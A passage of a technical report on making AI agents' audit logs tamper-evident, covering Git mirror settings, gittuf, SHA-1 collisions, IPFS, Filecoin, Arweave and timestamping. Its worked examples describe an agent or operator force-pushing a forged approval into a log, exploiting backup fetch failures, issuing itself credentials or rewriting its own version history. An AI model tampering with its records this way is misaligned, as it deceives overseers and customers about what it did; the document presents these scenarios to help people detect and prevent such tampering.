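git config receive.denyDeletes true
```

Git's `receive.denyNonFastForwards` setting makes the server reject any update that is not a fast-forward, even a forced one. `receive.denyDeletes` extends the ban on deleting the default branch to all branches, so nobody can delete a branch and push a different history under the same name. Both settings are in a file on the server, so they don't stop an agent that can log in there and edit the file.

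Commercial hosts offer protected branches, which let an administrator block force pushes to a branch and prevent its deletion. The administrator can also lift these protections, rewrite the branch and restore them a minute later. The agent's credential should therefore allow it only to add commits, not to change branch rules, create new credentials or delete the repository.

An agent can also gain rights indirectly, through the automated jobs that many hosts run when someone pushes a commit. These jobs often have their own credentials. Nesbitt describes a flaw in Forgejo, a program for running a Git host, that its developers fixed in October 2026. Submitting a code review could start a job from any commit, including one from someone else's copy of the project, and Forgejo would run that job as trusted. If such a job holds a key to the backup, anyone who can influence the job may be able to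 use the key.

A safer arrangement reverses the direction of copying. An account that the agent cannot use fetches the log from the first host, and the agent has no credential for the backup at all:

```
git init --bare agent-log.git
cd agent-log.git
git fetch https://host-a.example/acme/agent-log.git \
    refs/heads/main:refs/heads/main
```

The last line tells Git to copy the source's "main" to the backup's "main". It has no plus sign in front to force the update, so Git refuses any update that is not a fast-forward. A deletion at the source doesn't reach the backup either, because there is nothing to fetch.

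Refusal causes a problem of its own. After a rewrite at the source, every later fetch fails as well, and the backup stops receiving new entries. An agent could exploit this by making one trivial rewrite in the morning and working unobserved for the rest of the day. The mirror job should therefore raise an alarm when a fetch fails, and save the new history under another name, such as "main-2026-11-03-1810". Both versions then survive. (So does any password that someone commits by mistake.)

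### Three remotes, two keys

Suppose the agent's machine in the dispute holds keys to hosts A and B. Host C belongs to an outside auditor, fetches from A every ten minutes and refuses rewrites. The recorder makes three commits, labeled here with short names instead of full hashes: f1 for the start of the freeze, d2 for the deletion and r3 for the agent's report to the user.

At 18:00 the agent, or the operator using the agent's keys, inserts an invented approval, p7, before the deletion. The history is now f1, p7, d8, r9. The deletion (d8) and the report (r9) have new hashes because their ancestors have changed. The agent or operator then force-pushes twice.

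| Time | Head of "main" at A | At B | At C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:10, after C's fetch | r3 | r3 | r3 |
| 18:01, after the force pushes | r9 | r9 | r3 |
| 18:10, after C's next fetch | r9 | r9 | r3 (update refused) |

The auditor can read the three heads with "git ls-remote", which lists a server's branch pointers without downloading the repository. Heads often differ for harmless reasons. If C had only fallen behind, r3 would be an ancestor of r9, and "git merge-base --is-ancestor r3 r9" would confirm it. Here the test fails, so the histories have forked. Running "git merge-base r3 r9" then finds the last commit they share, f1, and comparing the histories from there shows the approval that exists only at A and B.

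The auditor now knows that somebody rewrote a copy, but cannot tell from the mismatch alone which copy is true. A majority vote would pick the forgery. A and B agree because the same machine holds the keys to both, so they should count as one copy. The auditor also cannot assume that C is genuine, because the heads would differ in the same way if the approval had been real and an intruder at C had removed it.

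To decide between them, the auditor needs evidence from outside the repositories. Host A may have a record of a forced update at 18:00. The access lists show who could write to each copy. An email from 16:15 that quotes r3, or an anchor of r3 from that time, would show that the version without the approval already existed then. The approval could still be real and recorded late, but the operator would have to explain why it reached the log two hours after the deletion.

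If the rewrite had happened at 16:08, C would have fetched only the altered history. The compromise window is the ten minutes between C's fetches, however quickly the recorder pushes to A and B. Three matching heads show only that the copies agree now. They would also match if somebody had changed the log before C first fetched it, or had obtained the keys to all three hosts. A dishonest host can also show different histories to different clients.

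Git's replacement feature can mislead an auditor who is comparing histories. It displays one object in place of another without changing any hash, so the log could show altered text under the correct commit hash. The auditor can switch the feature off with "git --no-replace-objects log", and can also run "git fsck" on a fresh clone to check that the stored objects match their hashes.

### What a shared key costs

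An invented calculation shows how much depends on independence. Suppose each copy has a 5% chance per year of falling to someone who wants to rewrite it, and the three risks are independent. The chance that all three fall is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

or 1 in 8,000. Now suppose the operator also keeps one master credential that opens all three accounts, for instance in a password manager or through a single company login, and that this credential has a 2% chance of leaking. The total becomes

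0.02 + 0.98 × 0.000125 ≈ 0.0201

or about 1 in 50. The shared credential makes a complete rewrite roughly 160 times as likely, and adding a fourth or fifth host would hardly change the result.

If the agent is the adversary and already has the keys to A and B, its chance of rewriting all three copies is C's 5%, so three copies are about as safe as one. If a dishonest operator owns all three accounts, it can rewrite every copy, whatever the number of hosts. A customer who wants protection from the operator needs at least one copy in an account owned by the customer, an auditor or another outsider.

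Break-ins at hosted repositories are a realistic concern. In November 2026 the software company SAP said it had identified suspicious activity, which was within GitHub according to an internal notice, as Nesbitt reports from the news agency dpa. SAP told employees to check whether they needed to change their credentials. It did not confirm a press report of a hacker attack, and said it had found no sign of unauthorised access to customers' business data.

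### Version history in the agent's own directory

Conway Research's *Automaton* is an open-source agent that pays for its own computing and can edit its own source code while running and start copies of itself. According to the project's README, every modification is "audit-logged and git-versioned in ~/.automaton/", a directory in the agent's home folder, and its creator has "full audit rights to every change".

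The agent also has shell access to a Linux sandbox and can read and write files. Unless some control outside the README prevents it, an Automaton can run any of the rewriting commands above on its own history, or delete the directory that contains it. The README lists the agent's "constitution" and core laws as protected files, but not the Git history, and it describes no copy on an outside host. The creator's audit rights therefore cover only whatever history the agent has left in place. That history is still useful for debugging and for undoing a bad change, which may be all the developers intended, but it offers little evidence against an agent that could have altered it. The history may also disappear, because an Automaton stops when its balance reaches zero, and if the provider then clears the sandbox, the only copy is lost.

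A creator could fix most of this with one scheduled fetch from an account outside the sandbox. Each child agent would need its own fetch, because each runs in a separate sandbox.

Several companies now sell Git hosting designed for agents, which would put the history on someone else's servers from the start. Cloudflare's *Artifacts* is a versioned file system that works with ordinary Git programs, and an operator can create a separate repository for every agent session. Cloudflare's *Artifacts now in beta* (2026) announced the private beta in April. Artifacts stores the files and commits that the customer's software puts there, so it will contain an audit trail only if the recorder writes one. The customer can generate credentials through its programming interface, so an agent with access to that interface might be able to issue itself credentials.

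Entire, a host from a company co-founded by GitHub's former chief executive Thomas Dohmke, records more. According to Nesbitt, it syncs the agent's sessions and prompts into the repository, next to the code they produced, and replicates each repository across regions. An investigator could read the prompt that led to a commit. But agents and people push to the same branches, and the regional replicas belong to one provider. An operator using either product would still need a copy under separate control.

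### A signed record of branch changes

The branch pointer is the weak point, so one remedy is to log every change to it. The open-source project gittuf, which grew out of research at New York University, adds such a log to an ordinary Git repository. When a developer pushes, gittuf writes an entry with the branch's name and new commit hash, and the developer signs it. The entries form their own hash chain, called the reference state log. A separate signed policy lists the keys authorized to update each branch.

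To verify "main", a checker tests each entry's signature in order against the policy in force at the time, then confirms that the branch now points to the commit in the latest entry. In the example, a plain force push to A would leave "main" at r9 while the latest entry was still for r3, so verification would fail. An agent with an authorised key could sign a new entry for r9, but the log would then show that this key had moved the branch from r3 to a commit that does not descend from it, which is what the forger wanted to hide.

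To hide it, the forger also has to rewrite the reference state log. A force push can do this, because the log sits in the same repository under another movable pointer. Someone who kept an earlier copy would notice, but a newcomer would see a consistent repository. gittuf therefore works best with an outside copy or an anchor. It also makes the anchor more useful, because a hash of the reference state log fixes where all the branches pointed and who moved them, while a commit hash fixes only one line of history.

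Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of public source code and its version history, can supply an outside copy of a public repository. The French research institute Inria launched it in 2016. Each time it visits a repository, it saves a dated snapshot of the branches and the commits they point to, and it keeps those commits even if they later vanish from the original host. It identifies files, directories and commits by hashes compatible with Git's, so an auditor can look up r3 directly. Anyone can ask it to save a public repository.

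A visit between 16:05 and 18:00 would have preserved the original log in the example. But visits can be weeks or months apart, and few operators would publish a log that contains customers' data. The archive is meant for source code, so an operator can't count on it to take a new log every few minutes. It is better suited to preserving the agent's software, which the code provenance field in Bindschaedler and colleagues' event format identifies by hash. If that software is public, the archive may have the exact version that ran, even after its maker has taken it down.

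### Weak hashes and the move to Git 3.0

Everything so far assumes that two different objects never share a hash. Git has used the SHA-1 hash function since 2005. In 2017 researchers at the Dutch institute CWI and at Google published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. In 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin demonstrated a more flexible attack, which lets the attacker choose a different beginning for each file. Chacon, a co-founder of GitHub, estimates that a deliberate collision now costs a few tens of thousands of dollars. An accidental collision is still practically impossible, since by his estimate it would take about 1.4 septillion random files in a single project.

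In these collision attacks, the attacker creates both files. A second-preimage attack would be much worse, because it would let an attacker match the hash of a file that someone else had already made. Nobody has shown a practical one against SHA-1. Chacon considers the collision risk to Git so small in practice that he opposes the planned switch to SHA-256, which he thinks would take enormous effort for almost no benefit. He points out that in a software project, the attacker would first have to pose as a trusted contributor and get the harmless file accepted.

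His argument is weaker for an audit log, because the suspect may be the one writing the files. An operator could prepare two versions of an attachment, such as a screenshot of an approval request, and push only one. In a dispute, it could swap in the other, and every commit hash, mirror and anchor of a commit hash would still match. But the operator would have to make both versions before the first push, when it may not yet know what it will need to hide. The known attacks also leave blocks of random-looking data in the files, which would stand out in a text log but not in an image or a PDF.

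Git has defended against this since version 2.13.0 by using a hardened form of SHA-1, according to DeployHQ's *Git 3.0 on the horizon*. The hardened form looks for patterns that known collision attacks leave behind and rejects any file that contains them. Git for Windows has just added faster versions of the same check as an option. The protection depends on the software that reads the repository, and one participant in a 2025 developers' meeting questioned whether every implementation has it, according to notes on the Git mailing list.

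A recorder that already computes SHA-256 epoch roots can avoid most of the problem by writing each root into the commit message and anchoring it. A swapped attachment would keep its SHA-1 name but no longer match the SHA-256 payload hash in the event record. This adds almost no overhead and works on any host today.

The alternative is a repository that uses SHA-256 throughout. Git has been able to create one since version 2.29 in 2020 (Corbet, 2025, *Git considers SHA-256, Rust, LLMs, and more*). SHA-256 will become the default for new repositories in version 3.0, according to Git's list of breaking changes. In October 2025 Corbet expected that version in 2026, but it has slipped. In the release notes for the preview of 2.98, the developers describe 2.98 as the third-to-last release before 3.0, according to Nesbitt. Git usually publishes a release every two or three months, so 3.0 will probably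 arrive in 2027.

The hosts' support for SHA-256 lags behind Git's. In September 2026 DeployHQ listed full support for SHA-256 repositories in Forgejo, experimental support in GitLab and none in GitHub or Bitbucket. GitLab invites users to try the feature on test projects. At the 2025 meeting, developers disagreed about whether to delay Git 3.0 until SHA-1 and SHA-256 repositories could work together, and one asked whether people would end up with repositories they couldn't push anywhere. An operator who wants to copy a SHA-256 repository to three independent companies already can't use GitHub, the largest host.

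The new default could also interrupt an existing backup routine. If a recorder creates a new repository for each session, the repositories it creates after an upgrade to Git 3.0 would use SHA-256, and GitHub would reject the pushes unless it had added support by then. Setting the format explicitly with "git init --object-format=sha1" or "git init --object-format=sha256" keeps the upgrade from changing it.

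Converting an existing log to SHA-256 is harder than starting a new one with it. In Git's transition design, SHA-256 replaces SHA-1 in object names and in the references between objects, so every commit in a converted repository gets a new name. An anchor of the old head then matches nothing in the new repository unless a table maps the old names to the new ones. The operator should keep the SHA-1 repository unchanged, record its last commit hash in the first new commit after the conversion, and anchor that new commit. Otherwise an auditor could be unable to tell a conversion from a rewritten history, and a dishonest operator could exploit that.

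## What does content-addressed storage add, and what keeps the data there?

A force push can replace the log readers see because a Git host serves whatever commit the name "main" currently points to. In content-addressed storage, a reader instead requests data by its content identifier (CID), an address derived from the hash of the data, so nobody can put a different log at the same address. The best-known such system is the InterPlanetary File System (IPFS), a network of computers, called nodes, that fetch files directly from one another.

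An auditor who has the CID can therefore take the log from a stranger, or even from the suspect, and check whether it is the right one. But the CID doesn't ensure that anyone still holds the data. Someone has to store it, and usually someone has to pay for the storage. Since 2024, several organisations that did this on IPFS have stopped.

### From a file to a CID

An IPFS program cuts a file into fixed-size blocks, often of 256 KiB, and hashes each one. A 600 KiB log becomes two full blocks and one of 88 KiB. The program then writes a small root block that lists the three hashes, and derives the file's CID from the root block's hash. The blocks form a Merkle tree in which a node can have many children instead of two.

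Updating a copy of a growing log this way takes little bandwidth. If the recorder appends 50 KiB, only the last block and the root change, and someone who has the old version downloads only those. But inserting a line near the start shifts every later block boundary, so all the blocks change.

A file that fits into one block needs no root block. This is the CID of "hello" in hexadecimal, with a space added for legibility:

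```
f01551220 2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824
```

The long part is the ordinary SHA-256 hash. In the prefix, "f" stands for hexadecimal, 01 for the CID version, 55 for raw bytes, 12 for SHA-256 and 20 for the hash's length (32 in decimal). Programs usually print the same CID in a more compact alphabet, where it begins "bafkreibm6".

For a larger file, the CID depends on the settings as well as the content. With 1 MiB blocks, the 600 KiB log would fit in a single block and have a different CID. The number of links per root block and the wrapping around each block also affect the CID. An auditor who adds an unaltered log to IPFS under different settings will therefore get a mismatch, the same kind of false alarm caused by two ways of writing the same JSON event.

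One remedy is to keep the blocks and their structure together in a CAR file, the standard archive format for IPFS. *Infura's IPFS Service is Shutting Down August 15, 2026* (Filecoin, 2026) warns people who move data between services to use the "import" command in Filecoin's tool on such archives, because "add" splits the files again and changes their CIDs. A recorder can also avoid the problem by keeping files small. An epoch of 100 events takes about 51 KB at the 512 bytes per event that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured. If the recorder stores the epoch as one raw block, its CID contains the file's plain SHA-256 hash, which an auditor can check without IPFS software.

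### Finding the blocks and checking them

Balduf, Keizer and colleagues (2023), in *The Cloud Strikes Back*, describe how a node retrieves a file. With the checking included, the steps are:

1. The node asks the peers it is already connected to, typically a few hundred, whether they have the CID.
2. If none does, it searches a distributed hash table, a directory spread over the network's publicly reachable nodes. The 20 nodes whose IDs are closest to the CID hold provider records, which list who offers the data.
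3. It looks up the providers' network addresses, connects and requests the root block.
4. It hashes the root block and compares the result with the CID. If they match, it reads the hashes of the other blocks from the root, requests those blocks and checks each one in the same way.

A provider can refuse to answer, but it can't substitute an altered block, because the hash would not match. Retrieval is fairly quick. *Design and Evaluation of IPFS* (2022) found that three quarters of retrievals of a half-megabyte file from Europe took under two seconds, including the search.

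The first step exposes CIDs to other nodes, which operators may overlook. A node broadcasts the CID it wants to its neighbours, and Balduf and colleagues recorded such requests for nine months with a single monitoring node. Anyone who sees a CID can try to fetch the data, so a log with customers' details needs to be encrypted before it goes on IPFS, especially since the operator cannot recall copies that others have made.

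### What a reader gives up by using a gateway

Most people open a CID in a browser through a gateway, a web server that fetches the blocks and delivers the file. This is convenient and fast. *Design and Evaluation of IPFS* reports that a gateway with a cache served 76% of requests in under 250 milliseconds. But it leaves the last step of the retrieval, checking the hashes, to the gateway, which may skip it, so the reader has to trust the gateway as they would an ordinary website. In the imagined dispute over the deleted customer table, a dishonest or hacked gateway could send the insurer a log with an invented approval while the browser's address bar showed the correct CID.

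A reader can download the raw blocks or a CAR file from the gateway and check them locally. Shipyard, which employed the core IPFS maintainers, built a gateway that does this in the browser. In May 2026, Shipyard began redirecting visitors from its public gateways to the new one. Readers who use it still have to trust the site that delivers the checking code.

### Pinning, clean-up and expiry

IETF's *An overview of the InterPlanetary File System (IPFS)* (2020) explains that other nodes receive a file added to IPFS only when they ask for it. Until then, the only copy is on the machine that added it.

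Readers' copies are a poor substitute for a backup, because a log that nobody reads gains none. Researchers also give different accounts of when a reader's node offers a downloaded file to others. Balduf and colleagues write that a node by default registers itself as a provider of everything it downloads. *Studying the workload of a fully decentralized Web3 system* (2022) instead attributes the scarcity of copies to users having to take an explicit step to offer a downloaded file. According to *Network-level Censorship Attacks in the InterPlanetary File System* (2025), a downloader may act as a provider for several hours, depending on its settings, while the file remains in its cache.

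A node's clean-up routine, called garbage collection, eventually deletes cached blocks to make room. Pinning exempts a file from it. The operator can pin the log on its own node or pay a pinning service to do so, but an outsider can also pin it without asking anybody:

```
ipfs pin add <CID>
```

A force push cannot change a copy that an outsider has pinned. If the agent or the operator rewrites the log, the new version gets a new CID, and the outsider's pin still holds the old version. This is the main thing IPFS adds to the Git arrangement, where a backup had to actively reject rewrites.

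The provider records expire too. With the standard settings of Kubo, the most widely used IPFS program, a provider renews its records about every 22 hours, and the nodes that hold them discard any record not renewed within 48 hours, so a provider that disappears drops out of the directory within two days. Molecule's *Data storage* explains that once every node that pins a file has gone offline, the CID still exists as an address, but no node can supply the file.

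If the operator in the dispute unpinned the log after the complaint, a customer who had saved the CID could still reject an altered version, but could not read the original because the CID is only a hash. IPFS keeps no trustworthy record of when anyone first published a file, so the CID has to reach an outsider or an anchor early.

### How many hosts there really are

Balduf and colleagues surveyed the network 101 times between 18 April and 26 May 2023 and found an average of about 25,800 nodes. Almost 80% of those that served the directory ran in commercial clouds, and the three largest cloud companies hosted 51.9%. Nearly 95% of the content had at least one provider in a cloud. Much of it probably had other providers too, so the share that would vanish if the cloud companies withdrew is probably lower. Still, copies pinned with two different services may sit in the same company's data centres.

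*Design and Evaluation of IPFS* had reported a far more dispersed network a year earlier, with nodes in 152 countries and less than 3% of them in clouds. Most of the difference in cloud share comes from how each study counted nodes. The earlier study counted every internet address it saw over the whole period, so a home computer whose address changed often was counted many times. Balduf and colleagues counted the nodes in each survey and averaged the results. They saw more than 86,000 addresses across their 101 surveys, over three times the number of nodes in a typical survey. Their method is better suited to showing who holds the data today.

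*Studying the workload of a fully decentralized Web3 system* found little replication. A small set of providers held most of the CIDs, and some of these providers belonged to NFT.Storage, a free service for files linked to digital collectibles.

None of the three studies tracked a set of CIDs over the years to see how many remained retrievable, which is what an operator choosing storage for an audit log would most want to know. Balduf and colleagues sampled 200,000 CIDs a day from requests they observed, which probably favours content that people still use, whereas nobody opens old audit logs until there is a dispute. An operator can get better evidence with little effort by fetching a few random old epochs every month from a machine that has no copy of them.

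### The services that closed

NFT.Storage stopped accepting new uploads to its free service on 30 June 2024. In *Important Product Updates*, it promised that existing data would remain accessible and pointed users to paid services. In April 2025 NFT.Storage (2025) announced that it was winding down and that a fund linked to Filecoin would take over its stewardship. Two other firms continued to run the storage, so users kept their data but depended on successors they had not chosen.

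Infura, a service from the company behind the MetaMask wallet, introduced a minimum charge of $5 a month in September 2025. MetaMask later announced on its *IPFS* page that uploads and pinning would stop on 3 August 2026 and that all access would end on 15 August. Anyone whose only copy was on Infura had to export it by then.

A paid account can also lapse. MetaMask's *IPFS pricing changes FAQs* describes Infura's rules, under which a failed payment led to suspension after 15 days and permanent deletion after another 30. An operator that wanted a log to disappear could have let a credit card expire, and the loss would have looked like an oversight.

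The shared infrastructure has also been shrinking. Cloudflare (2024) began moving its public gateway's traffic to ipfs.io and dweb.link in May 2024. Shipyard later ran both gateways, but Protocol Labs, the company where IPFS began, declined to renew its funding. Wood and Schmahmann (2026) announced in *The end of IPFS at Shipyard* that Shipyard's IPFS work would finish on 30 September 2026. Kubo and the in-browser gateway would have no dedicated maintainers, and Shipyard would stop running the public gateways and the bootstrap nodes, the built-in contacts that new nodes use to find the network. Protocol Labs owns the domains and was to decide their future.

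The open-source programs still work, and CIDs remain valid for any copy of the data. An operator who already relies on IPFS should keep CAR files elsewhere and record the addresses of a few nodes it can connect to directly. For a new project, IPFS is harder to recommend than it was a year ago as the only place to keep a log.

### Filecoin: payment against proof

Filecoin is a storage market built by Protocol Labs, with its own blockchain. In its original form, a client and a storage provider agree on a deal that fixes the data, the price and an end date, and the provider puts up collateral. The provider encodes the data into a physically distinct copy, proves that it has done so, and must then keep proving that it still holds the copy. BlockEden.xyz's *Filecoin's Onchain Cloud Transformation* (2026) explains that a provider that misses a proof loses part of its collateral. The network checks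 each piece of storage once a day. The same article advertises "cryptographic proof updated every 30 minutes", but 30 minutes is the length of the window for submitting a proof.

The newer Filecoin Onchain Cloud uses a simpler test, called proof of data possession. The blockchain holds a Merkle root of the data and selects random positions, and the provider must return the data at those positions with inclusion proofs. Filecoin promised hourly checks when it introduced the service, but its later mainnet announcement gives an interval of 24 hours. The client's payments stop if the provider stops submitting proofs.

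Random checks are good at catching a provider that has discarded a lot of data, but can miss small losses. Suppose each daily proof tests five positions and the provider has lost a tenth of the data. The provider has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of passing one proof and about a 1 in 7 million chance (0.9¹⁵⁰) of passing thirty in a row. If it has lost only one part in 10,000, it has a 98.5% chance of passing all thirty. In a log, that part could be the entry about the deletion, and someone would discover that it was missing only by fetching the whole log and checking it against the CID.

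A proof of possession also doesn't oblige the provider to give the data to an investigator. Filecoin's guarantee lasts only as long as somebody pays for it, and that will usually be the operator. A customer that expects a dispute is therefore safer paying for its own storage deal.

### Arweave: one payment for good

Arweave charges the uploader once, with no later payments. Most of the fee goes into an endowment, which the network uses to pay miners, the computers that store the data, when their other income falls short. Arweave's *Protocol* describes the aim as giving miners incentives to collectively keep multiple copies of everything. An operator cannot make an upload lapse by closing an account, so Arweave suits a log that might incriminate the party paying for it.

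Whether one payment can last for good depends on the price of storage. If a year's storage costs c today and the cost falls by a fraction r every year, the total for all future years is

c + c(1 − r) + c(1 − r)² + … = c / r

If storage costs fall by 0.5% a year, as Arweave's design assumes, this comes to 200c, or 200 years of storage at today's cost. The assumption is cautious, because storage costs have historically fallen much faster. However, the endowment is held in Arweave's own token, AR. If AR lost 90% of its value relative to the cost of disks, the endowment would cover 20 years instead of 200. The guarantee therefore depends on the token's value and on enough miners continuing to take part, and no contract obliges anyone to store the data if these fail.

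### Prices

| Service | Published price | Per GB |
|---|---|---|
| Filebase (pinning) | $7.50 a month for 500 GB, then $0.015 per GB | $0.015 a month |
| Pinata (pinning) | Extra storage on the 1 TB plan | $0.07 a month |
| Filecoin Onchain Cloud | $2.50 per TiB a month for each copy, minimum two copies | about $0.0046 a month for both |
| Arweave | One payment in AR, quoted for each upload | Varies with the token's exchange rate |

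The pinning prices may have changed, because Filebase's price list and Hunter's announcement, *Pinata's New Pricing*, are both undated. Filecoin adds $0.024 a month for each data set, which is more than the storage charge for any log smaller than about 5 GB. At launch, Filecoin described the $2.50 rate as a limited-time offer for early adopters, so the rate is a weak basis for a budget over several years.

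Filebase offers 5 GB of free storage and Pinata 1 GB, each with a limit of 500 files. An agent that writes one event a second and pins every epoch of 100 events as its own file reaches the file limit in 14 hours. Combining each day's epochs into one file avoids this, but the larger file's CID again depends on the block settings.

### Names that can move

A log gets a new CID with every change, so readers need a way to find the latest version. The InterPlanetary Name System (IPNS) provides a fixed address, which is the hash of a public key. The holder of the matching private key signs a record that maps the address to a CID.

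Like a branch, the name can be moved to point to a different log. Suppose record 8 points to the original log. The key holder can sign record 9, which points to a log with an invented approval, and nodes will replace record 8 with record 9 because its number is higher. Both signatures are valid, and record 9 contains no link to record 8. The original CID still leads to the original log if somebody has pinned it, but a reader who follows the name won't see that log. The key holder can also give different records to different people.

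DNSLink does the same job with an internet domain by storing the CID in a text entry that anyone who controls the domain can change. Links to an agent's metadata under ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard for agent registries, can also lead to different content over time if they use a changeable address. The Ethereum Name Service at least records each change on a blockchain.

npm's *Interplanetary Git Service (IGiS) Remote Helper* lets a programmer push a Git repository to IPFS in either way. Pushing to "ipfs::" stores the repository under a new CID each time, and pushing to "ipns::key:mysite" also updates the name. The CID offers some protection against the swapped attachments that SHA-1 makes possible, because its stronger hash covers the contents of the Git objects. Anyone who keeps only the name loses that protection.

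A recorder can use IPNS safely if the name serves only as a convenient way to find the latest file. The recorder should write the previous file's CID into each new file, which makes a hash chain, and send every CID to an anchor. An auditor can then follow the name to the latest file, trace the chain back, and compare its CIDs with the anchored ones.

### Gitlawb: a Git host with optional permanent storage

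Gitlawb, an open-source Git host for developers and AI agents, combines several of these parts. Each user or agent has a key pair instead of a password, and its software signs every push. Each branch update has a ref certificate ("ref" is Git's word for a branch or similar pointer), which the project's README defines as a signed record of the update. If somebody moved "main" from the original history to the one with the invented approval, the certificate would show which key was used, much as an entry in gittuf's log would. The nodes also announce branch updates to one another, so traces of a change may survive elsewhere.

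An operator might expect such a system to keep recent data on IPFS, older data on Filecoin and a permanent copy on Arweave. The software does less by default. A node stores repositories on its own disk and the accompanying metadata in a Postgres database, both of which its owner can edit. Gitlawb's README of July 2026 gives this picture:

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Signed pushes, cloning and fetching, storage on the node | Working |
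| Pinning on IPFS through Pinata | Optional; the node's owner has to supply credentials |
| Copies on Arweave through Irys, an upload service | Optional; the owner has to configure it |
| Storage on Filecoin | Not mentioned |
| Protected branches and full control over who may write | Planned |
| Private repositories | Not enforced; the README advises treating public nodes as public |
| Reliable copying between nodes | A stated goal |

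The README is unclear about whether owner checks are already in place. One passage describes the owner's signature as required for a push, but the roadmap lists owner checks as still to be built. Until the developers finish that work, a valid signature identifies who pushed a change but may not show that they had the right to.

An operator that runs its own node without the optional parts has an ordinary Git server with better signatures. With Arweave turned on, a copy leaves the operator's control, provided that someone checks that the upload arrived and an outsider knows which copy to look for. The certificates also need to be copied outside the operator's control, with the same checks, because one that exists only in the owner's database can disappear along with the branch history it describes.

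## How does a public timestamp work, and how long does its proof last?

The author of a Git commit can set its date to anything, and a CID doesn't include a date. If the operator in the imagined dispute produces a log that contains an approval, the auditor needs to know whether that version of the log existed before the customer complained. A public timestamp can show that it did, if somebody obtained one before the complaint. The timestamp ties a hash to a date that the operator doesn't control, and outsiders can check it later without the operator's help.

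### From the lab notebook to the newspaper

Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, started from the notebooks inventors use to date their ideas. The pages are sewn in and numbered, so removing one leaves traces in the paper. A digital file has no paper to show tampering, so Haber and Stornetta wanted to timestamp the data itself and make false dates infeasible even if the timestamping service colluded.

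The simplest timestamping service keeps a dated copy of every document, but its operator can read the documents, the copies need a lot of storage, and they may be lost. If clients send only a hash, the operator learns nothing about the contents. If the service also signs the hash together with the time and returns the result, it doesn't need to store anything, but it can still sign a false time.

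Haber and Stornetta dealt with this by linking the certificates. Certificate number n is

C_n = (n, t_n, id_n, y_n, L_n)

where t_n is the time, id_n identifies the client and y_n is the hash the client sent. L_n holds the time, client and hash from the previous request, plus a hash of the previous linking information. Once the next request has arrived, the service also tells the client who made it.

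Suppose the recorder's hash gets certificate 501 at 16:05. Someone who doubts the date can ask the holder of certificate 502 to show it, since it must contain the recorder's hash, then ask the holder of 503, and so on. If the operator bribes the service at 18:00 to issue another certificate for 16:05, the new hash will be missing from the certificates that other clients already hold. To hide this, the service would have to invent a chain of fake clients longer than the most suspicious challenger would check.

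This works only if enough clients keep their certificates and answer questions. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, replaced the list with a Merkle tree and proposed printing each day's root in newspaper advertisements. Libraries keep newspapers on microfilm, so a forger would have to alter copies in many places. According to Decentralized Thoughts (2020), the company Surety has used these ideas since 1995 and has the longest-running chain of hashes. Photographs from 2018 show Haber with the current hash circled in red in The New York Times.

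The 1991 paper also makes an early case for routine anchoring. Haber and Stornetta imagine a company that stamps all its documents at creation, before it can know which few will turn out to be incriminating. They also suggest collecting the hashes of a day's documents in one log and stamping only the log, which is close to anchoring an epoch.

### Asking an authority to sign the time

Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, define the usual format for signed timestamps, better known as RFC 3161. A timestamp authority is a service that signs a hash together with the current time. The exchange goes as follows:

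1. The recorder hashes the data, here a file containing the epoch root. It builds a request with the hash and the name of the hash function, usually adding a nonce, which is a large random number.
2. It sends the request to the authority.
3. The authority adds the time from its own clock and a serial number, signs everything and returns the result, called a token.
4. The recorder confirms that the authority reported no error, that the signature is valid, that the hash and hash function are the ones it sent, and that the certificate belongs to the right authority.
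5. It compares the time with a clock it trusts, or checks that the token contains its nonce. A matching nonce shows that the response is new and not a replay of an old one.

The OpenSSL program can do most of this:

```
openssl ts -query -data epoch.bin -sha256 -cert -out epoch.tsq
curl -H "Content-Type: application/timestamp-query" \
    --data-binary @epoch.tsq https://tsa.example > epoch.tsr
openssl ts -verify -data epoch.bin -in epoch.tsr -CAfile tsa-root.pem
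```

The whole exchange usually takes less than a second, and the token gives the time to the second or better.

RFC 3161 doesn't require any link between one token and the next, so it lacks the protection that Haber and Stornetta built in. An authority that colludes with the operator can sign the hash of the invented approval at 18:00 and date it 16:02, and the token will pass every check above. Anyone who steals the authority's key can do the same. Once the theft is known, correctly dated tokens become suspect too, because a backdated token has an equally valid signature. An honest authority can also issue a token with the wrong time if its clock is wrong.

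Neither the authority nor the thief can make an existing token fit a changed log, because the hash would differ. An operator can reduce the risk of false dates by having two unrelated authorities sign each root, since a forger would then need the help of both. It also matters who chose the authorities, because a customer has little reason to trust a token from one that the operator owns.

### How OpenTimestamps uses Bitcoin

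Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer, designed OpenTimestamps to remove the need for a trusted authority. It uses Bitcoin as Surety used the newspaper. Bitcoin's blockchain is a hash chain of blocks, each containing a batch of transactions, and thousands of computers keep copies. Miners compete to add the next block, and a new one is added about every ten minutes on average. Each block's 80-byte header contains the hash of the previous header, the time, and the Merkle root of the block's transactions. Anyone changing an old block would have to redo the computing work for that block and every later one.

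Todd's announcement describes the process in enough detail to follow one file through it:

1. The client, a program on the user's computer, hashes the file with SHA-256.
2. It appends a nonce of 16 random bytes and hashes the result. Only this second hash leaves the computer, so an outsider who guesses what the file contains can't confirm the guess by hashing it.
3. An aggregation server collects all the hashes that arrive within one second and combines them in a Merkle tree. It sends the root to a calendar server.
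4. The calendar server stores the root and promises to get it into Bitcoin and to keep the finished proof available to the public.
5. The client writes a proof file, with the ending ".ots". It contains the nonce, the hashes leading up to the calendar's entry, and the calendar's address. The proof is now pending, about a second after the start.
6. The calendar combines the entries it has waiting in another Merkle tree and puts that tree's root in one Bitcoin transaction. A miner later includes the transaction in a block.
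7. The user runs "ots upgrade". The client downloads the missing part of the path, from the calendar's entry to the block, and saves it in the proof file, which is now complete.
8. To verify the proof, the client hashes the original file, repeats every step in the path and compares the result with the Merkle root in the block's header.

In the last step, the client gets the block header from a Bitcoin node on the verifier's own computer. The node can delete old transactions to save space because the proof already contains the path from the transaction to the header. One sample proof included with the software timestamps a file containing "Hello World!" in block 358,391, from May 2015. Its path has eleven hashes, enough for a block of up to 2,048 transactions.

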